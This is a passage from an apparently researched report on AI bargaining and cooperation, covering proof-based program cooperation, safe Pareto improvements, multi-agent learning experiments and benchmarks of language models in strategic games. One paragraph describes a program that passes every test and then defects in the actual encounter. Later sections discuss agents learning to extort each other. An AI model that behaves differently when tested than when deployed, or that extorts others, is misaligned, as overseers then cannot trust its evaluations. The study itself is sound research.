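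The two programs need not be copies. Suppose different people wrote them, and let *A* be the statement that the first program cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. The first program's code implies that if *B* is provable, then *A* is true, and the second's implies that if *A* is provable, then *B* is true. So if both statements are provable, both are true, and Löb's theorem then yields a proof of both. The programs can be in different languages and even use somewhat different systems of proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper in which language models write programs that respond to each other's code, repeats the derivation for two copies in an appendix.

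FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a useful definition of the best possible program of this kind, but found several obstacles.

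No real program can search through every possible proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limited FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. Löb's original theorem is not enough for this version, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that it fits within the limit. The statement to be proved also mentions *k*, so its proof may grow as the limit does. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two limited FairBots cooperate whenever *k* is above some threshold. The proof grows much more slowly than the limit, partly because large numbers take few symbols to write (a million takes only 20 binary digits). Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two limited FairBots would cooperate, and without hints all of them at first gave the wrong answer.

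Critch's theorem covers any two programs that each cooperate on finding a proof that the other will, if their limits on proof length are high enough. This removes CliqueBot's fragility, but searching for a proof takes an enormous amount of computation. Critch's example of a large limit is 10<sup>100</sup> characters. Even with a limit of 100 characters and an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10<sup>130</sup> strings to check. A clever theorem prover would not check them one by one, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right proof quickly.

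The history of these results gives some reason to doubt that isolation kept agent foundations from being useful. The 2014 paper had six authors, including Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote MIRI's research agenda. The six drew on economists' work and compared the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for functional decision theory. Critch was at MIRI when he wrote the 2016 paper, and a leading logic journal published a version of it in 2019. Paul Christiano, another author of the 2014 paper, later led the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback. AI companies adopted that technique but not proof-based cooperation, so a lack of contact with AI developers is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

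By 2022 the subject had moved into a university, the University of California, Berkeley, where Critch, Dennis and Russell all worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Their paper *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) named the area open-source game theory and listed ten open problems. They included human institutions in the theory, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's code. They argued that contemporary game theory is poorly equipped for such cases, because even the outcome of a single game can be counterintuitive.

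For example, one program they studied, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. This rule sounds more generous than FairBot's, but two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by the same four steps the proof exists. The outcome depends on which action needs a proof, and a designer who relied on intuition would probably choose the wrong program.

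### Machine-checked results and partial knowledge

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since made the theory more rigorous. Earlier work had assumed that the proof system had certain convenient properties. Duclaux and colleagues chose a particular system and formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, but a reader has to trust only ten definitions and the underlying software.

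More than half of those lines prove that the system can check its own proofs with a tolerable amount of work. Earlier authors had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length, which is enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

They also settled what happens when FairBot, with a limit on the length of its proofs, meets CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left as an open problem. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. So when the two meet, one must cooperate and the other must defect. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must be the one that defects. This is true for every limit on proof length, with no unknown threshold.

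The new work also found a mistake by Critch and colleagues. They had discussed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect", and had stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. In fact, given a high enough limit, it defects against everyone. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, and the statement would then be trivially true because the program does not cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Three specialists missed this in a program whose rule takes one line to state, which suggests that informal reasoning about larger programs is likely to be unreliable.

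Duclaux and colleagues worked out 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. Suppose FairBot is paired with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. The program searches for this proof, finds none and cooperates. To prove that the program will cooperate, FairBot must prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within FairBot's own limit. So even in this small mathematical world, FairBot may be unable to identify a program that is certain to cooperate.

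All these results assume that each program can read the other's code in full. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each program only the probabilities of facing each possible program. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently in the actual encounter. They proved that the only stable outcomes in which the players do not randomise between programs are then those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For instance, if an opponent sees only how a program behaves in a set of tests, a player can submit one that passes every test and defects in the actual encounter.

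Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with a library of eight programs, including FairBot, CupodBot, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 and mutual defection gave each 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator lost 1. They simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. When programs had full access to each other's code, all 1,000 populations, each with a random starting mix, ended in universal cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. FairBot survived in every population.

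With partial information, each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues varied this threshold and the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed. The table shows the smallest share at which universal cooperation became an equilibrium when the information was about how the opponent behaves.

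| Required probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty removed** | 14% | 29% | 44% | 48% | 66% | 100% |

The change from defection to cooperation was abrupt. With a required probability of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. Information about the text of the opponent's program gave the same pattern with different thresholds. For a required probability of 50%, for example, the threshold was 7% instead of 14%.

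These percentages are of little use for predicting how real AI systems would behave. Picking one program out of eight takes three bits of information, so removing 48% of the uncertainty takes about one and a half bits. There is no comparable short list of the AI systems a negotiator might face. The sharp thresholds also depend on the unsolved problem of whether the difficult proofs fit within FairBot's limit. If they do, about 96% of the populations with full access to code reach full cooperation. With partial information, cooperation then still wins at high levels of transparency, but there is no single threshold. The experiments do show that cooperation between such programs can survive without perfect knowledge, unless the programs require certainty.

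### Reducing the cost of conflict without choosing a winner

Reading an opponent's code helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players prefer the same outcome, mutual cooperation, to mutual defection. It helps less in bargaining, because programs that read each other can sustain many different splits. A and B, the two sides in the earlier dispute over 100, may still submit programs with incompatible demands.

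Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way around this in "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing" (2022). A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two AI systems bargain often, 20% of their bargains end in conflict, and each side loses 10 units in each conflict. Each side loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units per bargain. Now suppose they make a binding agreement to replace every conflict with a token conflict in which each side loses 1 unit, and they keep making the same demands. They still fail to agree in 20% of bargains, but the average loss falls to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 units.

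Neither side needs to know the 20% figure. If one side expects conflict in 5% of bargains and the other in 40%, the first expects its loss to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the second from 4 to 0.4. They also don't need to agree on a fair split. Disagreement over the split can prevent an ordinary compromise. For example, two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both reject a coin toss to decide who swerves, because each expects to do better without it.

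Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how an agreement can keep the players' incentives the same. They start with a version of Chicken in which the column player can also concede. If Column concedes, Column gets 0 and Row gets 8. Column always does better by swerving, so both players can ignore the option to concede. The table gives the payoffs for the rest of the game and for a token game that the players could agree to play instead.

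| Row's choice, Column's choice | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the token game, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, having bound themselves to act in the original game according to what they write. For example, if Row writes "dare" and Column writes "swerve", Row dares, Column concedes, and Row hands over 3 of the 8 it receives. Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the gain from daring against someone who swerves and the loss from daring against someone who dares are both halved. In both games, it is an equilibrium for each player to dare one time in six. But every outcome of the token game is at least as good for both players as in the original game, and a clash is much less harmful.

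The argument needs three conditions. The players must be able to make binding joint commitments. They must never choose an action that is certain to be worse than another. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in action labels and payoff scale. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this last condition formally and studies commitments that need only be checkable afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to an outsider who must choose which of two games others will play.

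Even when the conditions hold, an SPI may not exist. The players need Column's option to concede, useless as it looks, to reach totals above 6. Most earlier methods need such an option to let the players do more than agree on a single outcome. Without it, payments between the players don't help either, because every outcome except the clash already totals 6 and none totals more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 whenever both of them write "dare". When that happens, they swerve in reality and owe the outsider exactly what the clash would have cost them. If each player independently writes "dare" with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players share this sum in advance. The scheme requires someone who can collect the debt.

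The surrogate goal from Clifton's agenda, which draws threats away from what the target actually values, is approximately a safe Pareto improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the target does not have to change its values in any broad sense, as long as it gives in to the new threats as readily as to the old ones. The threatener then has almost no reason to demand more than before.

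### Why agents might refuse

An agreement can be better for both sides than their usual way of bargaining without being the best choice for either. Oesterheld called this a gap in the justification for SPIs. In Chicken with an option to concede, if both players dare one time in six, each gets about 2.67 on average in the original game and 3.83 in the token game. But if Row could bind itself to dare before Column chose, and Column then swerved, Row would get 5. A rational Row would compare the token game with all the other commitments it could make, but the proof that the token game is an improvement compares it only with how the players would have played the original game.

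Researchers have partly closed this gap by making the improvement apply to any program an agent might have chosen. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé construct programs that renegotiate. Such a program follows the agent's original strategy unless the bargaining ends in conflict and the other side's program can also renegotiate. In that case, each program proposes outcomes that both sides prefer to the conflict, and they adopt one if their proposals match. The sides may still fight under the new outcome. In one of CLR's examples, two AI systems fight over what their successor will value but agree not to use a doomsday device.

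In the example of A and B, A might insist on at least 65 when B will concede at most 55. If their programs responded to every clash by splitting the difference, A would get 60, which is more than the 55 it would get by accepting B's terms, so A would have a reason to provoke clashes. If the programs instead fall back on an outcome that gives A 55 and B 35, each side gets what it would have got by accepting the other's terms, so neither gains by provoking a clash. This outcome wastes 10, while a war would waste 20.

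DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent prefers to use a program that renegotiates and is willing to accept at least this much: the agents submit their programs at the same time, the programs can read each other, and the agents' beliefs about each other meet certain requirements. The Center on Long-Term Risk would like to relax or better understand the assumptions about beliefs and the assumption that each side can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. It also suspects that SPIs may be harder to bring about when one side commits first. Commitment races make this possibility especially troublesome.

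Agents may also disagree about which SPI to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured this in random two-player games, generating 50,000 games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made SPIs much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem, since the players could now argue about how to share the gain. Negotiating an SPI to avoid a dispute about how to divide something can therefore start another such dispute, although players who fail to agree on an SPI are no worse off than before.

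A more serious worry is that protection from conflict encourages higher demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. Suppose the agreement that reduced what each side loses in a conflict from 10 to 1 leads one side to demand 5 more in every bargain, and the other side still gives way 80% of the time. The side that gives way now loses an average of 4.2 per bargain, with 4 in extra concessions (0.8 × 5) and 0.2 in token conflicts. It lost only 2 before the agreement, so it should refuse to take part. More frequent conflict would do less damage here, because each side would lose only 1 even if conflict were certain. If each side lost 5 in a token conflict, however, the agreement would leave both worse off once conflict occurred in more than 40% of bargains.

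CLR has proposed two versions of a condition that would rule this out. The weaker version requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part in the SPI, and the stronger version requires that they not depend even on whether the agent expects it to. The renegotiating programs of 2024 satisfy the weaker condition, but it is not known whether that is enough. If the stronger one is necessary, an agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, so that it still has something to lose when it decides. CLR calls both definitions provisional.

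### Which results depend on ideal agents

Proof-based cooperation is the most open to the charge of idealisation. It requires one program to prove from another's code how it will behave. Duclaux and colleagues concede that much work remains before their theory applies to realistic systems, especially to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. A neural network's code and weights are easy to copy, but nobody has a method for proving from them that a large language model will honour an agreement. Löb's theorem for limited proofs therefore has the same weakness as logical induction. Both guarantee good behaviour above an unknown threshold, but neither gives a method for building a practical approximation.

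CliqueBot, the crudest of these programs, is closer to practical use because it needs no proofs and depends more on hardware and record-keeping than on unsolved mathematics. Two copies of the same AI model could compare digital fingerprints of their files in a fraction of a second. They would still need confirmation that each was running the file it showed and that both had received the same instructions. The method would not work between systems from rival companies, because their files differ.

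The theorem about programs that look alike but act differently also survives, because its conclusion is negative. It does not assume that programs search for proofs, and it gives designers a reason not to trust any kind of transparency that hides the relevant behaviour. Engineers could apply it without approximating an ideal agent. They would only need to ask whether a rival could change what its system does in a crisis without changing what others can see.

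SPIs vary in how much they depend on programs reading each other's code. The programs that renegotiate do depend on it, so they are nearly as exposed as FairBot. The simpler agreements need only commitments that somebody can enforce. Courts, deposits and payment platforms already enforce some agreements between companies, but two hostile governments may have no one to enforce theirs.

The assumption that demands stay the same is a different kind of idealisation, because researchers can test it on existing systems. They could have two AI systems bargain when the loss from conflict is 10 and again when it is 1, then compare the demands. If the demands rise, the agreement is not safe for those systems, even if the theorem is sound. Researchers could test few of the assumptions in agent foundations this directly.

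## Tests of bargaining theory with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers have trained programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma by trial and error since the 1990s, so they did not need advanced AI to test whether learning agents cooperate. Defenders of AI conflict research can therefore argue that experiments have been available to correct their theory almost from the start. If a lack of experiments held agent foundations back, AI conflict research does not share that problem. How much this helps the defenders' case depends on whether the experiments could have shown the theory to be wrong.

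In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each program, called an agent, adjusts its parameters to make actions that earned high rewards more likely. Standard methods treat the environment as fixed, but each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

### Learning that anticipates learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. An agent remembers only the last round, so its strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. A naive learner adjusts these probabilities to improve its own return and treats the other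 agent's strategy as fixed. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up losing an average of 1.98 each per round, which means they nearly always defected.

The alternative, called LOLA after the initials of the paper's title, takes into account the other agent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected return. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the adjustment that a naive opponent would make next. That adjustment depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can influence it.

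Suppose, for example, that the opponent cooperates with the same probability whatever happened in the last round. A naive learner then does best to defect every time. But suppose the first agent's probability of cooperating is higher by *g* after the opponent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2*g*, discounted by a factor of 0.96. If *g* is above 1/1.92, or about 0.52, the opponent's next learning step is towards cooperation. If *g* is smaller, widening the gap still slows the opponent's drift towards defection. This effect on the opponent's learning gives a LOLA agent, but not a naive learner, a reason to widen the gap.

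Pairs of LOLA agents lost only 1.06 a round. Their play matched tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues also tried a game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 for any coin it takes, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs the other agent 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from behaviour.

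LOLA agents also assume that their opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* traces LOLA's failures to this kind of overconfidence, in which each agent goes ahead expecting the other to adapt. *COLA* (2022) calls the behaviour "arrogant" and says it can drive agents away from outcomes where their learning should settle. Two drivers in Chicken make much the same mistake when each expects the other to swerve.

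### Agents from separate training runs

Bargaining problems have many outcomes that could be called cooperative, while the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one. Clifton predicted in 2020 that developers who trained their agents separately would probably end up with agents playing different equilibria. By March 2021, he and three co-authors, including Stastny and Treutlein, had tested this with LOLA. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* used a version of Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

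| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

When the players meet repeatedly, at least three conventions are reasonable. Always choosing Bach gives the largest total payoff, always choosing Stravinsky gives equal payoffs, and alternating gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Alternating is the Nash bargaining solution if both players get zero when they fail to coordinate, because its payoffs have the largest product.

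Stastny and colleagues trained 40 pairs of LOLA agents. They tested the agents in self-play, against the partner they had trained with, and in cross-play, against agents from other training runs. They also tested a more elaborate form of tit-for-tat, in which the researchers choose what counts as cooperation. Some of the tit-for-tat agents tried to maximise the total payoff, and others also tried to avoid inequality. The table gives average payoffs per round.

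| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both maximising the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, both avoiding inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, trained separately, with different aims | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In self-play, nearly every pair of LOLA agents settled on one of the three conventions. In cross-play, both players did worse on average than if either had given in, since player 1 can get 2 by accepting Stravinsky and player 2 can get 1 by accepting Bach. They did no better than two players each tossing a coin every round, who would average 1.50 and 0.75. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated as well as agents trained together.

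Game theory gives good reasons to expect this result. The threat of punishment can make many different conventions stable in a repeated game. LOLA tends to produce agents that punish, so agents with different conventions may punish each other for not following the same one.

When two agents have learned different conventions, each of which is an equilibrium, neither can average more than it would by adopting the other's convention. Both may do much worse. Suppose player 1's agent learned the Bach convention and player 2's learned the Stravinsky one. Player 1 gets 2 under the Stravinsky convention, so it can't average more than 2 against player 2's agent. If it could, it would have a reason to deviate from that convention, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't average more than 1 against player 1's agent.

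*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the study, added a coin-collecting game in which the fairest outcome differs from the one with the largest total payoff. It scored each pair of agents on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of these two standards. Tit-for-tat agents with the same aim scored 0.82 or 0.95, depending on the aim. Agents with different aims scored only 0.12 when the aims were assigned one way round, but 0.92 when they were swapped, presumably because in the second case each agent was content with less than the other was willing to give.

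Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a list of acceptable aims. When such an agent detects that its opponent is pursuing a different aim, it picks again from its list instead of punishing. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up on the inflexible agent's terms. Developers therefore have a reason to build inflexible agents, and if they all do, agents with different aims will again punish each other. The same incentive drives commitment races, and experiments like this one let researchers measure it.

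### Testing a theory and illustrating it

An experiment tests a theory only if it could have had a result that counted against the theory. The zeros in the last row of the payoff table illustrate bargaining theory rather than test it, because the set-up guaranteed them. The researchers trained one agent to prefer Bach and the other to prefer Stravinsky and gave them no way to respond to the disagreement, so anyone could have worked out the result from the payoffs.

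The LOLA result is closer to a test, because nobody told those agents which convention to learn. All 40 runs could have settled on the same one, and separately trained agents would then have cooperated. Something like this happened in the coin game, where LOLA agents mostly learned fairly equal outcomes. When Stastny and colleagues grouped these agents by the standard they came closest to, pairs from different groups did little worse than pairs from the same group. The risk that separately trained agents fail to cooperate therefore depends on how much their learned conventions vary, which the theory does not predict.

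The researchers wrote that they were illustrating the problem, and the draft called the poor LOLA results unsurprising. Some of their choices suit an illustration better than a test. They chose training settings by how well agents did in self-play. In the concert game, they discarded tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the total but had learned the equal split. Those agents might have cooperated with the ones trained to avoid inequality, so leaving them out made disagreement look more certain than it was.

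In a related project, Clifton and Maxime Riché designed an algorithm for agents that keep learning while they interact. The agents' developers agree on a measure of the common good and on how the agents will learn, and each agent punishes the other if it breaks the agreement. Clifton wrote in March 2021 that he did not think the algorithm had much real-world applicability. He valued it for illustrating strategic considerations and for giving him and Riché practice in multi-agent learning.

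These experiments also can't settle whether more capable agents would avoid bargaining failure, which is the question that matters most for advanced AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that superintelligence on both sides would not have guaranteed a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis, because greater bargaining skill does not remove the need to choose among incompatible agreements. An agent made of five probabilities can't test this claim, because it can't recognise that its partner follows a different convention, let alone propose a compromise. The theory predicts that such an agent will fail, but so would a critic who expects cleverer agents to reach agreement, so the failure doesn't favour either view.

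### Cooperation between similar agents

A better example of a test is *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, in which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) wanted the benefits of agents reading each other's code without requiring full transparency. In their model, two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives only a number that measures, perhaps with some error, how different the two are.

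In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player's policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below a threshold. That number is the distance between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the distance becomes 0.1, so its own policy defects 20% of the time and the other policy defects 10% of the time. The player gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from the other's, so it does better to leave its threshold at 1.

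Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every cooperative outcome that full transparency can. They also proved that in certain symmetric games, and with a sensible measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This removes the disagreement over which equilibrium to choose, but only in games where the players' positions are interchangeable, which the two concert-goers' positions are not.

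Partial similarity can also leave a game without a stable outcome. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) calls an outcome stable if no agent would gain by changing its plan, given some probability *b* that a similar agent makes the same change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection expects 4 − 3*b* instead of 3, so cooperation is stable if *b* is at least a third. But the paper proves that some symmetric two-player games have no stable outcome of this kind for any *b* strictly between 0 and 1.

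Learning agents may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a harder version of the game, in which a network has to produce a complicated mathematical function to cooperate. Full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection gave each −5. They trained the networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

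They then added a preliminary stage that trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. With this stage, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, consistent with the theorem about equal payoffs.

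The runs without the preliminary stage showed a learning problem that the theorems could not. A policy of cooperating only with similar policies is the best response to itself, but defecting is better against almost any other policy, so ordinary learning does not lead towards it. Even with the preliminary stage, the networks soon unlearned some of their cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, along with the fact that real opponents are not randomly generated. They also supplied the measure of similarity themselves, whereas real agents would need a trustworthy way to obtain one.

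### Embedded agency in multi-agent learning

Agent foundations now has experiments too. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) bring its ideas into multi-agent learning. Most of them work at Google, and one is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. They argue that an agent facing other learners must treat itself as part of the world, as "Embedded Agency" urged, because the others are forming beliefs about it. Their agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations. This leads them to reason as evidential decision theory recommends, so they can cooperate with similar agents.

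Each agent must predict the other's predictions about it, which creates an infinite regress. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, a device from a 2015 paper led by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Using this device, they prove that idealised agents can predict one another consistently. Each agent comes to act optimally given its beliefs, though these may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. The agents consider every computable universe, so the theory is at least as idealised as logical induction.

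Three months later, seven of the same researchers published an experiment, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies chosen at random. The agents weren't told whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the other player's moves and adapt during the game, without any change to their parameters. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate without LOLA's assumptions about how the opponent learns.

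Weis and colleagues proposed a testable explanation for their agents' cooperation. An agent that adapts to its opponent can be extorted, because a stubborn opponent can make cooperation the agent's best reply and still take the larger share. When two agents each try to extort the other, both move towards cooperation. If this is right, cooperation should disappear when agents don't need to work out whom they are facing. The researchers removed that need in two ways, by telling agents their opponent's identity or strategy and by leaving out opponents with fixed strategies. Both times the agents ended in mutual defection. In separate tests of the steps, a new agent learned to extort a frozen copy of an adaptive one, and two agents that had learned extortion became more cooperative when they trained against each other.

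One of the experiment's two training methods was inspired by the embedded-agency framework. It trains a model to predict the agent's own actions along with everything else, and uses the predictions to choose better actions. This partly answers Daniel Dewey's remark in 2017 that he knew of no system that applied AIXI. But the other method, a standard one not based on the framework, also led to cooperation. The experiment therefore supports the explanation based on extortion, and gives little reason to think that producing cooperation requires a theory of embedded agents. It also did not test the framework's most distinctive claim, that similar agents can cooperate by treating their own choices as evidence about each other.

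The two programmes' use of experiments thus differs largely in timing. The first experiment on Clifton's prediction about separately trained agents came less than a year after the prediction, while the experiment just described came more than seven years after "Embedded Agency". MIRI published its agenda in 2014, three years before LOLA. A similar agenda written today could draw on learning agents from the start, although it would still need claims as easy to check as Clifton's.

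This work also has links to AI companies. Several of the researchers behind LOLA did their research at OpenAI, and Weis and colleagues all work at Google, but both teams report results on small games, not on products. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to the large models that companies now train, because these already adapt to what they read. However, their evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players do not have to choose between rival ideas of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, an adaptive agent might learn its partner's convention and avoid a clash, but an agent that had learned extortion might insist on its own convention.

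## Tests of strategic theory with language models

Reinforcement-learning agents like these can play only the games they trained on, whereas a language model can play any game that a researcher describes in words. It can also talk to its opponent and write out its reasoning. Researchers can therefore give one model many different incentives, or many models the same incentive, to check how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the situation and how much from the agent.

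### One dilemma and fifteen models

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each built on one of six standard two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. Cobben and colleagues had 15 models each play both sides of the stories, and counted how often each model chose an action that led to the largest total payoff. The table gives the percentages for seven of the models.

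| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 71 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 50 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 2% to 98% in the same stories, so the stories' payoffs alone cannot explain the models' behaviour. A game theorist could reply that the models' own payoffs differ from those in the stories, just as people who refuse offers in the ultimatum game may care about more than the money. For example, a model that cares about people on both sides of an arms race is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

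Cobben and colleagues have some evidence for this reply. When they removed the stories from 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models defected, which is the Nash equilibrium, 91% of the time on average. Models given a story had to decide for themselves what counted as a good result, which was fairly clear from the numbers alone.

Changing the prompt can also alter a model's behaviour about as much as changing the model. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The recent models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were in both studies, and in the stories they had cooperated in 75% and 59% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

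The result in Battle of the Sexes, the game with the two concert-goers, is harder to explain by what the models value. Both players want to choose the same option, but on average the models did so only 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from coin tosses. Each model played a copy of itself, but this similarity did not help. If both copies reason that each player should pick its own favourite, they pick different options. This failure is consistent with game theory. If a player's favourite is worth 2 and the other option 1, the players agree only four times in nine in the equilibrium where both randomise. They always agree in the other two equilibria, and the theory does not determine which of the three the models will play.

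### Four mechanisms that should all work

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways, known from game theory, to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Players can meet the same partner repeatedly, or change partners each round and see each new partner's record. They can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, or agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. For the last two, the language models proposed the terms and then voted on them.

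Tewolde and colleagues proved that each kind of mechanism can make stable any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. For mechanisms that rely on further rounds, the proof assumes that those rounds are likely enough. They then collected more than 50,000 decisions from the six models. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which models with above-average payoffs became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this result for reputation.

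| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
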